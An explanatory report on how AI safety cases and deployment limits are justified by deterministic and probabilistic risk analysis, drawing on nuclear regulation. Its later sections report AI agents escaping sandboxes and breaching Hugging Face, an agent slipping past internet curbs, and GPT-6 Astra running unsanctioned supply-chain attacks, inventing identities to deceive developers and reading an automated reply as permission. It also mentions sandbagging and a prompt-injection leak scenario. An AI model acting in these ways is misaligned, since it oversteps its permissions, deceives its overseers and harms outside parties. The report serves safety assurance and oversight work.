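# Safety cases that justify limits on AI deployment by probabilistic risk

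## What safety cases, operating limits and the two kinds of analysis are

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organization that builds or runs the system writes the case, usually before a major decision, such as starting up a plant or releasing a product. A reviewer looks for flaws in it, and then a board or regulator decides. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and high-rise builders have since adopted it, and since about 2024 researchers, governments and companies have tried to apply it to AI.

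Firms used to show that a design was safe by showing that it followed the design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made that approach look inadequate, since a firm could comply with every rule and never examine whether its own plant was dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends the same change of approach for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. It places the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. The argument also has to concern outcomes. A developer that ran the best available tests or followed a standard must still explain why doing so makes serious harm unlikely enough.

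Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives (what counts as safe enough), arguments, evidence and scope. Limits on deployment are part of the scope, which covers who can use the system, in what way and with which safeguards running.

### A coding agent with no internet access

Suppose a company wants to give its engineers a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs with little human help. The company allows the agent to run code but not to access the internet, so it puts the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other machines.

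The company might claim that when approved engineers use the agent in the sandbox, it cannot damage or send data to any computer outside the company. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "claim" to mean a statement about the system that is either true or false. The argument is the reasoning that connects the claim to the facts. Here, the argument is that the agent must send something to an outside machine to harm it, data can leave the sandbox by only a few routes, and the company has closed all of them. The evidence is whatever establishes those facts, such as the network configuration and the log of a test in which the agent was told to get out, tried each route and failed.

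Then a reviewer raises a defeater, which is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. The agent gets software packages from an internal store that fetches missing ones from the internet, so it could leak a stolen password by requesting a made-up package with the password in its name. The company can answer this defeater by freezing the store's contents and running the test again. A harder one to answer is that an engineer may copy the agent's code out of the sandbox and run it on the company's live servers, where the network block doesn't apply. The company must then either narrow its claim to what happens inside the sandbox or add a control, which is any measure that prevents, detects or reduces harm. For example, it might require human review before code leaves the sandbox.

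The safety case now depends on several conditions: only approved engineers have access, the AI model connects only to the frozen store, and no code leaves without review. Each is an operating limit, a condition within which the safety case holds. If the company drops one, the argument fails, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Three documents that a safety case is not

The log of failed escape attempts is a test report. It might record forty attempts, all of which failed. A safety case also needs an argument that forty attempts are enough and that the agent was really trying. Test reports without such an argument are not a safety case, however many there are.

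Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modeling as building scenarios that lead step by step from a source of danger to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. For the coding agent, one scenario might run from a malicious package to a stolen password to a customer's losses. Touzet and colleagues insist that a safety case cannot replace this work, because it is not usually meant to map every path to harm. They want risk models to inform safety cases. Risk models also need safety cases, because an estimate of expected losses does not settle whether those losses are acceptable.

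A safety case is most often confused with the developer's safety framework, a company-wide policy for managing the risks of all its most capable models. Frameworks typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stated safeguards in place. Developers often define these thresholds in terms of uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from access to an AI system. A safety case covers one system in one setting. It may well rest on the finding that the system falls below every threshold in the framework, but that finding alone shows only that the developer followed its own policy. Buhl and colleagues say the developer must also justify the framework by explaining why a system below the thresholds is safe enough to deploy in the chosen way.

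### Where operating limits come from

British nuclear regulation ties limits to safety cases more tightly than AI practice does. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to every nuclear site licence, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. Condition 23, reproduced in ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide*, requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to use it to "identify the conditions and limits necessary in the interests of safety". The operator must comply with these "operating rules" at all times, and once ONR has approved a rule, nobody may alter it without ONR's approval.

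Each operating limit therefore comes from the argument in the safety case. ONR tells its inspectors to scrutinize any rule that managers have introduced without support from the safety case, and to challenge rules that serve commercial targets. Someone in the control room should be able to trace each limit back to the danger it guards against.

ONR also wants limits that people can check. Whether plutonium in a glovebox could start an accidental chain reaction depends on its mass, its arrangement and the materials around it, among other things, and an operator cannot work that out on shift. ONR prefers a limit that allows no more than one container of a given type in the glovebox at any time, which anyone can check by looking. The procedure for moving containers in and out is an instruction and belongs in a separate document. Limits should also include a safety margin, which is a deliberate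 gap between the permitted operating point and the point at which harm is expected. Without one, an instrument that has drifted could give a reading within the limit when the limit has been breached.

According to ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, many limits come from deterministic analysis of severe faults, while others may come from probabilistic analysis (both defined below), such as how long a plant may run with a piece of safety equipment out of service. Some limits keep the plant's operation consistent with the assumptions in the safety case. For example, if the analysis assumes a weekly check, staff must perform it every week. ONR adds that compliance with the limits does not by itself satisfy ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", the British rule that an operator must keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it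 is worth.

Safety cases can still be hard to read. ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) sets out the aim of returning them to their original purpose as practical documents that support safe operation, which implies that many have drifted from it.

An AI system has no pressure gauge, but a developer can restrict it in similar ways. For the coding agent, the main kinds of limit might look like this:

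| What the limit restricts | A version that someone can check |
|---|---|
| Users | Only engineers on a named list have accounts |
| Tools | The agent can edit files and run tests; it has no email or payment tools |
| Network access | The only connection is to the frozen package store |
| Autonomy | The agent stops after two hours and waits for a person |
| Domain of use | Internal web software only; no code for medical devices |
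| Supervision | An engineer reviews code before it leaves; the agent halts when monitoring is down |

Real deployments are often much looser. In the example that Buhl and colleagues sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant reports suspected violations of the usage policy to a member of staff. Their sketch also includes a limit that reactors have less need of, because people can learn to get more out of a model that hasn't changed. The safety case allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and the developer must write a new case once that allowance is used up.

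### One broken pipe, two analyses

Most power reactors pump water past hot fuel. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes, and an emergency system has to cool the fuel, which keeps producing heat even after the chain reaction stops.

Deterministic analysis checks whether a system meets fixed criteria in chosen severe conditions. It gives a pass or fail without estimating how likely those conditions are. The American version for this accident is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*. Engineers assume that a pipe in the cooling system has broken. They must consider breaks of different sizes and locations, up to a complete severing of the largest pipe with water pouring from both ends, and calculate whether the emergency cooling is adequate. The metal tubes around the fuel must stay at or below 2,200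 °F (about 1,200 °C), and no more than 17% of their thickness may oxidize. Further criteria cover hydrogen, the shape of the core and long-term cooling.

The assumed break is a design-basis event, one of the severe but credible events that the plant must withstand. The 2,200 °F figure is an acceptance criterion, the standard that a test result or a risk estimate must meet before operation is allowed. Engineers must allow for errors in calculating how hot the fuel gets after a break, so that there is a high probability of staying within the criteria. This is the only use of probability in the analysis, which does not consider how often pipes break.

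Probabilistic analysis is an estimate of how likely the possible accident sequences are and how much harm each would do. For the same pipe, the analyst estimates how often breaks of each size occur and how often the cooling would fail after such a break, multiplies the two, and adds up the results:

frequency of uncooled breaks = (f₁ × p₁) + (f₂ × p₂) + …

where each f is the yearly frequency of breaks of one size and each p is the probability that cooling fails given a break of that size. Take some invented numbers. Small breaks happen once in 1,000 years of reactor operation, and cooling then fails one time in 1,000, which gives one uncooled small break per million years. Large breaks happen once in 100,000 years, and cooling then fails one time in 100: one per ten million years. The large break is the harder test of the cooling system, yet in this example the small one leads to an uncooled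 core ten times as often.

The "given" in the definition of p matters because one earthquake can both break the pipe and disable the pumps. The frequencies are also hard to estimate. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report on pipe ruptures combined the judgments of a group of experts, but the results depended so much on how the judgments were combined that the report recommended no single set of figures for every use.

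### Why nuclear regulators use both

The NRC's early rules were deterministic. According to the NRC's own history, its staff asked what could go wrong and what the consequences would be, and answered from experience, test results and expert judgment. They also relied on safety margins and on defense in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that no single failure causes harm. Probabilistic analysis added the question of how likely each accident was.

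The first big probabilistic risk analysis for reactors, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400, presented very low accident probabilities with far more confidence than its data justified. After an outside review, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) disavowed the study's executive summary. Two months later, in 1979, a small loss of coolant and operator error destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. The study had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, by the agency's historian, credits the accident with saving probabilistic risk analysis.

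WASH-1400 thus identified the important risks well but estimated the total risk poorly, which largely explains why regulators kept both analyses. A fixed test still protects people when the probabilities are badly wrong, but only against the events it includes. A probabilistic study can find combinations of modest failures that nobody had chosen to test, but its numbers may be poor. In 1995 the NRC adopted the policy that probabilistic analysis should complement the deterministic approach, and Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, stress that risk results are never the sole basis for a decision. Touzet and colleagues compared the nuclear industry with aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations and found some mixture of the two analyses in every one.

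### When no fixed test demands the control

The coding agent might pass every containment test, with no law or company policy requiring anything further. An analyst might still estimate that having a second engineer approve each change would halve the expected damage from bad code but take several hundred working hours a year. May the company adopt that control, or a regulator impose it, on the grounds that the reduction in risk is worth more than the hours? More generally, may a control be justified by how much it reduces risk when no deterministic analysis or fixed rule requires it?

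In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began requiring nuclear plants to withstand a complete loss of alternating-current power for a specified time. Siu and colleagues report that probabilistic findings prompted the rule. Risk estimates can also weaken the case for a control. The NRC later relaxed some requirements on combustible gas after risk studies showed that the required controls would not have worked in the accidents that mattered most.

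The term "deterministic" is hard to apply to AI. An engineer can assume that a reactor's largest pipe breaks because the reactor has a largest pipe, but nobody can identify the worst possible prompt. Lee and colleagues observe that classical safety cases assume well-understood components that give the same output for the same input, whereas developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and its behavior varies with the wording of a request. Touzet and colleagues see this opacity as the obstacle to strong deterministic assurance for current AI.

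That view is probably too pessimistic about the sandbox, which is ordinary engineering, because a tester can check whether a firewall blocks every connection, whatever the model inside it attempts. The view seems about right for a claim that the model will refuse a harmful request. Calling a pass-or-fail test of an AI system "deterministic" draws an analogy with reactors, which has to be tested separately for the barriers around a model and for the model's own behavior.

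## Deterministic evidence for limits on AI systems

Reactor licensing is one of several precedents for requiring a fixed test, however unlikely the failure it covers. An airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the most critical point of takeoff. Bank regulators test banks against a fixed recession or market crash, although banks manage most of their risk by estimating likely losses. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which certifies that submarines stay watertight and can recover from flooding, goes furthest. According to Touzet and colleagues, it accepts only evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test, and it excludes probabilistic risk assessments from certification because nobody can verify them. Cybersecurity fits the pattern least well because its fixed element is often a score for how severe a software flaw is, which doesn't show what a system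 can withstand.

Touzet and colleagues argue from this comparison that AI also needs both kinds of evidence. They hold that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that regulators should demand deterministic proof against them. The comparison supports requiring fixed tests more strongly than it supports requiring zero probability. An aircraft that passes the engine-failure test can still crash for other reasons, and the Navy describes its goal as "maximum reasonable assurance". These industries require a design to survive a short list of severe events, however low its estimated risk is.

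Touzet and colleagues say that current AI models can supply little deterministic evidence, for three reasons. A general-purpose model can do so many things in so many settings that nobody can write a complete and stable list of accidents for it to withstand. It may find a way around a rule that its developers thought it could not evade. And nobody can directly test some of the worst outcomes, such as humans losing control of an AI system. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports a similar concession from OpenAI, quoting the company calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" that it will struggle to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

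These reasons mostly concern the model itself, so the barriers around it are the better place to start.

### Isolation and permissions

A tester can check permissions the same way they would test the coding agent's network block. An agent that has no credentials for the payment system can't make a payment, whatever a malicious user persuades it to try.

Such checks establish only that the routes on the company's list are closed. To conclude that nothing can get out, the company must also assume that the list is complete, the software enforcing the limits has no exploitable flaw, and nobody has changed the configuration since the test. In 2026 OpenAI twice relied on assumptions like these and found them false.

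In July, during internal tests of hacking ability, several OpenAI models escaped the sandbox that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. The models got out by combining previously unknown flaws in a service that the sandbox depended on.

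An internal OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the May incident was. OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed testing, and by July 8 agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings. In a working safety case, the May incident would be a defeater, and tests that depend on the sandbox would stop until someone had resolved it.

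The second failure came on September 20, when an agent in a training run reached the live internet through a gap in the network restrictions. This time OpenAI had a safety case for the run. In a statement in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said the case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, because the agent found an open route after the barrier blocked its direct connection. The second seems to have held, since a human reviewer acknowledged an alert. But the run didn't stop automatically, as OpenAI had expected it to, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. Detection reduces risk only if it leads to a response, so the case also needed evidence that the automatic stop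 would work.

Testing a firewall is still useful after both incidents, since the September agent's first attempt failed because the connection was blocked. But the incidents weaken the inference from "we closed every route we know of" to "there is no way out". That inference is riskier for AI than for a reactor, because a capable agent may spend days searching for a gap in the safeguards, which water from a broken pipe cannot do. In July, many agents also pooled what they found.

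OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes from the July breach that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models". The company now wants defense in depth, with monitoring and training for better behavior alongside the barriers. It has also strengthened the barriers by training its frontier models without live internet access and having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. It still relies most heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how the model will behave.

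One of OpenAI's changes resembles a rule from reactor analysis, in which engineers assume both a broken pipe and the single worst failure of a safety system. OpenAI says it has built network controls so that the compromise of one workload or supporting service does not by itself open a path to the internet. A tester could check this deterministically by giving an attacker full control of each component in turn and seeing whether the remaining controls still block access to the internet. The test doesn't require anyone to estimate the likelihood of a compromise or find the actual flaw first, which matters a great deal when the important flaws are unknown.

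Even this test might not have caught the July escape, because those agents combined several flaws. A developer could require the sandbox to survive two or three simultaneous compromises, but choosing the number requires judging how likely such combinations are, which reintroduces probability into the argument.

### Formal proof about software

Testers find the flaws they think to look for, while formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. The usual example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what every other program on a computer may do). *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites it as a complete, general-purpose kernel that has been mathematically checked against its specification and therefore has a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

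*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists three things an engineer must supply for the method: a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E) and the property the system must have (Φ). The verifier then determines whether S satisfies Φ when operating in E. For the filter in front of the coding agent's package store, all three are manageable. S is the filter's code, E is any sequence of requests, and Φ is that no request for an unlisted package gets through. They are much harder to supply for the claim that a chatbot will never help anyone build a weapon, because S is a model with billions of learned numbers, E includes anything that anyone might type, and nobody knows how to write Φ.

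*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes much the same distinction. It says that formal methods might prove that AI-written code, the software scaffolding around a model and containment measures meet precise specifications, but that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behavior of frontier systems.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that a developer write a safety specification and a world model, a mathematical description of how actions affect the world. A verifier then checks whether the AI system, or just its output, meets the specification according to the world model. Checking only the output is more attractive because no one has to understand the system that produced it. For example, an opaque model might write a control program for a chemical plant, and the operator would run the program only if it came with a proof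 that the pressure stays within bounds. The proof would be only as reliable as the world model's description of the plant's chemistry. Where no full proof is available, the proposal allows weaker guarantees, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. Such a limit would be probabilistic evidence, though unusually strong.

Formal verification has also been held back because few engineers could use the tools and the work took enormous effort. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI coding agents could make it practical to verify many parts of the infrastructure that AI systems run on. Verified properties hold under all the conditions that the formal model includes, not "under all possible conditions", as the paper says.

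*Containment Verification* (2026) shows how much a proof can leave out. It aims for guarantees about the software boundary around an agent that hold however the agent behaves. The proof applies to a mathematical abstraction of that software, not to the Python program that actually runs. The abstraction omits timing, hardware behavior, interactions between concurrent processes, and side channels (indirect leaks of information). The paper also reports a case in which the verifier accepted the proof and every automated check passed, but the actions that mattered for safety went unmonitored. For example, a proof that every outgoing email goes to an approved address would succeed trivially if the specification didn't count anything as an email. The paper recommends combining the method with sandboxing and human review of the connection between the proof and the running program. A proof would have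 stopped the July breach only if it had covered the service that contained the flaws.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects several broader doubts about verification, including that nobody can verify a system capable of truly unexpected behavior and that formal reasoning can itself contain mistakes. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents a mathematical limit. Even if a verifier's proof rules are sound, individual cases can contain more information than the rules can capture, and more computing power doesn't help.

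These doubts probably matter less for proofs about operating limits than for proofs about the model itself. A developer who wants to restrict an agent's network access needs a proof about one filter, not a verifier that can settle every case. If the proof fails, the developer can simplify the filter until it succeeds. Nobody knows how to simplify a frontier model in that way and keep its abilities.

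### Inability arguments

A developer that can't prove a model will refuse to cause harm may still be able to use an inability argument, which shows that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues used one in their sketch of a safety case but didn't claim that the result would be sound. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops the argument in detail for hacking.

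Their template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and narrows it until a test can settle it.

1. The developer picks risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technically minded non-expert who uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must cover at least the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a model that is no help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.
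2. It chooses proxy tasks that stand in for the real attack. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player retrieves a hidden string of text by exploiting a flaw in a practice system.
3. It runs the tests. The claim survives if the model can't raise the non-expert to the level of the next tier of attacker, whom the template calls a cybersecurity apprentice. To know what score an apprentice would get, someone ideally has to test real people.

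If every step holds, nobody has to estimate how many attackers there are or how often they would succeed. This is the closest a test of a model's abilities comes to the emergency-cooling calculation, since both apply a fixed pass-or-fail criterion to a hard task. But engineers can use physics to connect a fuel tube's temperature with damage to it, while the link between a practice exercise and an attack on a power grid is a correlation that the developer has to defend.

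Goemans and colleagues list many ways the argument could fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly. They might not draw out its full ability, since better prompts, tools and further training can raise scores dramatically, and a hostile state might have training data that the evaluators lack. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Further training on the tasks is a partial check against this. The template recommends a conservative threshold to allow for weak testing, so that a model somewhat better than its score is still harmless. It has no proxy task for attacks unlike any seen before and relies on monitoring after release.

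Even an unbroken run of failures is statistical evidence. A model with a 7% chance of succeeding at each independent attempt would still fail forty times in a row about 5% of the time, and an attacker who could try a thousand times should expect around seventy successes. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their claims are binary, which treats a supported claim as certainly true, and suggest that future versions attach probabilities to them.

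The template is also partly out of date. In 2024 it described autonomous attacks by AI systems as speculative, and it used an inability argument partly because that was the simplest argument available. By August 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the highest level of cyber ability in its framework. Inability arguments may still work for weaker models and for other kinds of harm. They largely no longer work for hacking by the most capable models, so a developer has to show that its controls are good enough.

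### Capability thresholds

Safety frameworks turn judgments about a model's ability into rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model could introduce unprecedented ones. Under the framework, OpenAI must sufficiently minimize the risk of a High model before deploying it, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets.

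The rule is deterministic in that, once someone has put a model in a category, the consequences follow without any estimate of how likely an attack is. Choosing the category requires judgment, because test scores vary with the choice of tasks, the prompts and the number of attempts. The reactor rule specifies 2,200 °F, whereas OpenAI's levels are described in words, so people have to decide whether a set of scores matches them.

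Testing may not settle whether a system has crossed a capability threshold, as happened with Astra. OpenAI said it "cannot rule out the critical capability level at this time", according to Help Net Security, and tightened its controls while testing continued. A pass-or-fail rule needs a convention for such cases. If the burden of proof is on the developer, an inconclusive result has to count as crossing the threshold. Counting it as staying below the threshold would reward developers for testing badly.

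A threshold can also trigger safeguards too late. The model mainly responsible for the July breach was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it was running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure its capabilities. A rule that requires safeguards only for deployment does not cover a model that is still being tested.

After the breach, OpenAI built a test to measure how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of hacking evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. This result supports requiring those protections during internal tests too, but it is a change in a rate rather than deterministic evidence. Whether the remaining rate is low enough depends on how many agents the company runs and how much damage each breach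 would do.

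## How the probability of harm is estimated

Estimating harm from a test's breach rate also requires estimates of how often the situation comes up and how much damage follows. Risk analysts have long used three questions from Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of risk: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Touzet and colleagues describe the answers as a triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequence, and a risk analysis is a long list of these triplets.

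Keeping likelihood and consequence separate is useful. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million both have an expected loss of $100, but few companies would treat them the same way.

Touzet and colleagues complain that most published estimates of AI risk measure only what a model can do. A score on a hacking test is at best one input to answering the second of the three questions.

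### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows each way it could develop. The coding agent can serve as an example again, with invented numbers. Ten times a year, it opens a file containing hidden instructions to leak a password. It obeys one time in five, so it attempts two leaks a year. A monitor raises an alert for 90% of attempts, and staff stop three quarters of those in time.

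| Branch | Calculation | Leaks per year |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | 2 × 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Alert, but staff act too late | 2 × 0.9 × 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Alert, and staff act in time | 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.35 attempts stopped | 0 |

The total is 0.65 leaks a year, or about two every three years. In the same tree, a perfect monitor would reduce the total only to 0.5, because staff would still be too slow a quarter of the time. An automatic stop that worked after every alert would instead reduce it to 0.2. A stop of that kind failed in OpenAI's September training run.

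A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from the harm back to its causes. For a password to leave the company, the agent must have the password, a route out must be open, and nobody must stop the transfer. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of causes joined by "and". Several things could open a route: the package store might fetch from the internet, an engineer might copy code to a live server, or the firewall might have a flaw. The analyst adds the probabilities of causes joined by "or", which is accurate enough when they are small. If these three have chances of 2%, 5% and 1% in a given month, there is about an 8% chance that at least one route is open. The tree also makes one inexpensive control obvious. If the agent never holds a real password, this harm can't happen even when a route is open.

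*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends working in both directions, because each can reveal paths to harm that the other misses. It also explains that the method fits AI less well than a power grid, because a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates. With a grid, an engineer can look up how often the generators, lines and breakers each fail and combine the results.

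The trees work best for the parts of the system around the model, such as the monitor, the staff and the firewall. The model itself is usually represented by a single branch, such as a one-in-five chance that it obeys, and that probability has to be estimated by another method.

### The risk formula

For misuse by people, Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula with three steps:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | it exists) × P(harm occurs | it is misused)

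The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a company is about to release a model that might be able to break into hospital networks. Its evaluators estimate a 50% chance that the model can do this, a 20% chance that someone will use it this way within a year if it can, and a 10% chance that such use would seriously disrupt a hospital. These three numbers are invented. Multiplying them gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or a 1% chance of serious disruption per year. If a disruption costs $50 million on average, the expected loss is $500,000 a year.

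The formula is correct by definition if each probability is conditional on the steps before it, but this condition is easy to break. For example, the 10% might come from a study in which ordinary volunteers attacked a mock hospital with the model's help. People who would attack a real hospital may well be more skilled. If they succeed 40% of the time, the estimate should be 4% a year instead of 1%, even though the model is the same. Accounting for who attempts an attack would instead lower the estimate if most people who try give up after an evening.

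The error can be much larger when there are several safeguards. Suppose one filter checks requests, another checks answers, and each misses 1 harmful attempt in 100. If the misses are independent, 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But a trick that fools the first filter might also fool the second one half the time, perhaps because the company trained both on the same examples. Then 1 attempt in 200 gets through, fifty times as many. The same problem arises when an earthquake breaks a reactor's pipe and also disables its pumps.

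Touzet and colleagues say that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook these dependencies between steps. One tool they suggest is a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which other steps each step's probability depends on. Another is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws each input at random from its plausible range and calculates the result, thousands of times over, to get a range of answers. The simulation has to include the dependencies too, because if it draws every input independently, it will rarely draw several bad values together and the range will be too narrow.

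The formula also needs a time period and a number of attempts, because small chances add up when people keep trying.

Because the inputs are so rough, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose bands instead of exact probabilities. They define nine likelihood levels, from odds of between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion, and six severity levels. A table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. Team members first make separate estimates, then compare their reasons where the estimates differ widely. They keep the highest estimate that is still supported after the comparison, to avoid understating the risk.

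A system's summary score is the risk level of its worst scenario. This prevents a serious risk from being averaged away, but it can hide the combined risk of many smaller ones. If a hundred independent scenarios each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is nearly 10%. The method also counts the scenarios at each risk level, and a reader would need to check those counts too.

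### Asking experts what a test score means

A developer usually knows how its model scored on a hacking benchmark and wants to know how likely an attacker using that model is to succeed. Very little data connects the two, so researchers have asked experts to estimate the likelihood of success from the benchmark score.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop in which participants related scores on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, to probabilities in a model of cyber risk. The participants included people from Cisco and the French research institute Inria. The resulting distribution can supply a rough probability for a future model from its Cybench score. The paper calls this a preliminary demonstration and suggests adding participants, discussion time and rounds of estimates, and extending the method to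 other steps of an attack.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from SaferAI, the organization to which most of Touzet's co-authors belong, sets out a fuller procedure.

1. The analysts choose an indicator for each parameter in the risk model, such as performance on a set of benchmark tasks.
2. They define five levels of capability, each represented by a benchmark task.
3. Each expert estimates the parameter at each level alone, giving a best guess and a range. The questions follow a protocol that is meant to reduce overconfidence.
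4. The experts discuss their first estimates together and then estimate again. The analysts combine only the second set.

A risk model often has tens of parameters, and estimating thirty of them at five levels would require 150 estimates in each round. SaferAI therefore spreads the rounds over a longer period and lets the experts answer in their own time.

An estimate obtained this way applies only to its scenario. For example, it might be the probability that a lone criminal gets past one stage of an attack on a medium-sized company, given access to a model that can solve a certain exercise. That estimate doesn't apply to a criminal gang or to an attack on a bank. It also assumes the defenses the experts had in mind when they answered, which may improve or get worse. A model that solves every exercise gets the same estimate as a much stronger one.

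The score may also be too low, because a test establishes only a lower bound on what a model can do. An expert can give a sensible estimate for the third level of capability when the model is actually at the fourth.

### From red-team effort to expected harm

A developer can directly measure how long it takes a red team, a group that attacks the developer's own safeguards, to get forbidden help from the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) starts from such a test. It is hard to judge by intuition whether the effort required would deter people, so the paper proposes a three-step "uplift model".

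1. Estimate the existing risk if the developer doesn't release the AI assistant. This depends on how much time it takes to cause the harm and how many novices are willing to spend that time.
2. Estimate the risk if the developer does release it. The developer starts with the risk without safeguards and then uses the red team's results to work out how much the safeguards reduce it.
3. Subtract the first estimate from the second. The difference is the harm that the release adds, in whatever unit the developer has chosen, such as deaths or financial losses per year.

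Here is an example with invented numbers. The harm is a novice breaking into a small company and doing $200,000 of damage. One in ten people who put in the hours an attack requires succeeds. The red team finds that getting past the safeguards adds 300 hours to an attack.

| Situation | Hours needed | People a year willing to spend them | Successful attacks a year | Damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
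| No assistant | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | $200,000 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 100 | 200 | 20 | $4 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 400 | 40 | 4 | $800,000 |

The release adds $600,000 of expected damage a year, compared with $3.8 million if it had no safeguards.

The only measured number is the 300 hours, and even that needs adjusting, because a professional red team may find in a week what would take a novice months. The numbers in the third column are probably the least reliable, since nobody has surveyed would-be criminals about how many hours they would spend. If 80 people would spend 400 hours instead of 40, the added damage rises to $1.4 million.

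The result also depends on each attacker having to find their own way past the safeguards. If somebody publishes a method that works, everyone else can skip the 300 hours of work, and the yearly rate of damage climbs toward $4 million until the developer blocks the method. A safety case that relies on the table therefore needs to include an estimate of how quickly the developer would notice the published method.

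Because the model subtracts the existing risk, its estimate depends on what else is available. If anyone can already download an equally capable assistant, the new one adds little risk, even if total damage is high.

### Rates observed in tests

Testers can also run a model many times and count how often it does something dangerous. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on September 28, 2026, that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

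According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

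The 29.2% is conditional on quite a lot:

- Everything happened in a simulation, and AISI considers this the main limitation, since a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently.
- AISI had turned off the cyber classifiers, which are filters designed to block this kind of activity.
- When Astra asked for permission to attack, as it often did, an automated reply told it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated.
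- The instructions mattered too. AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, and Astra then completed such attacks only occasionally.

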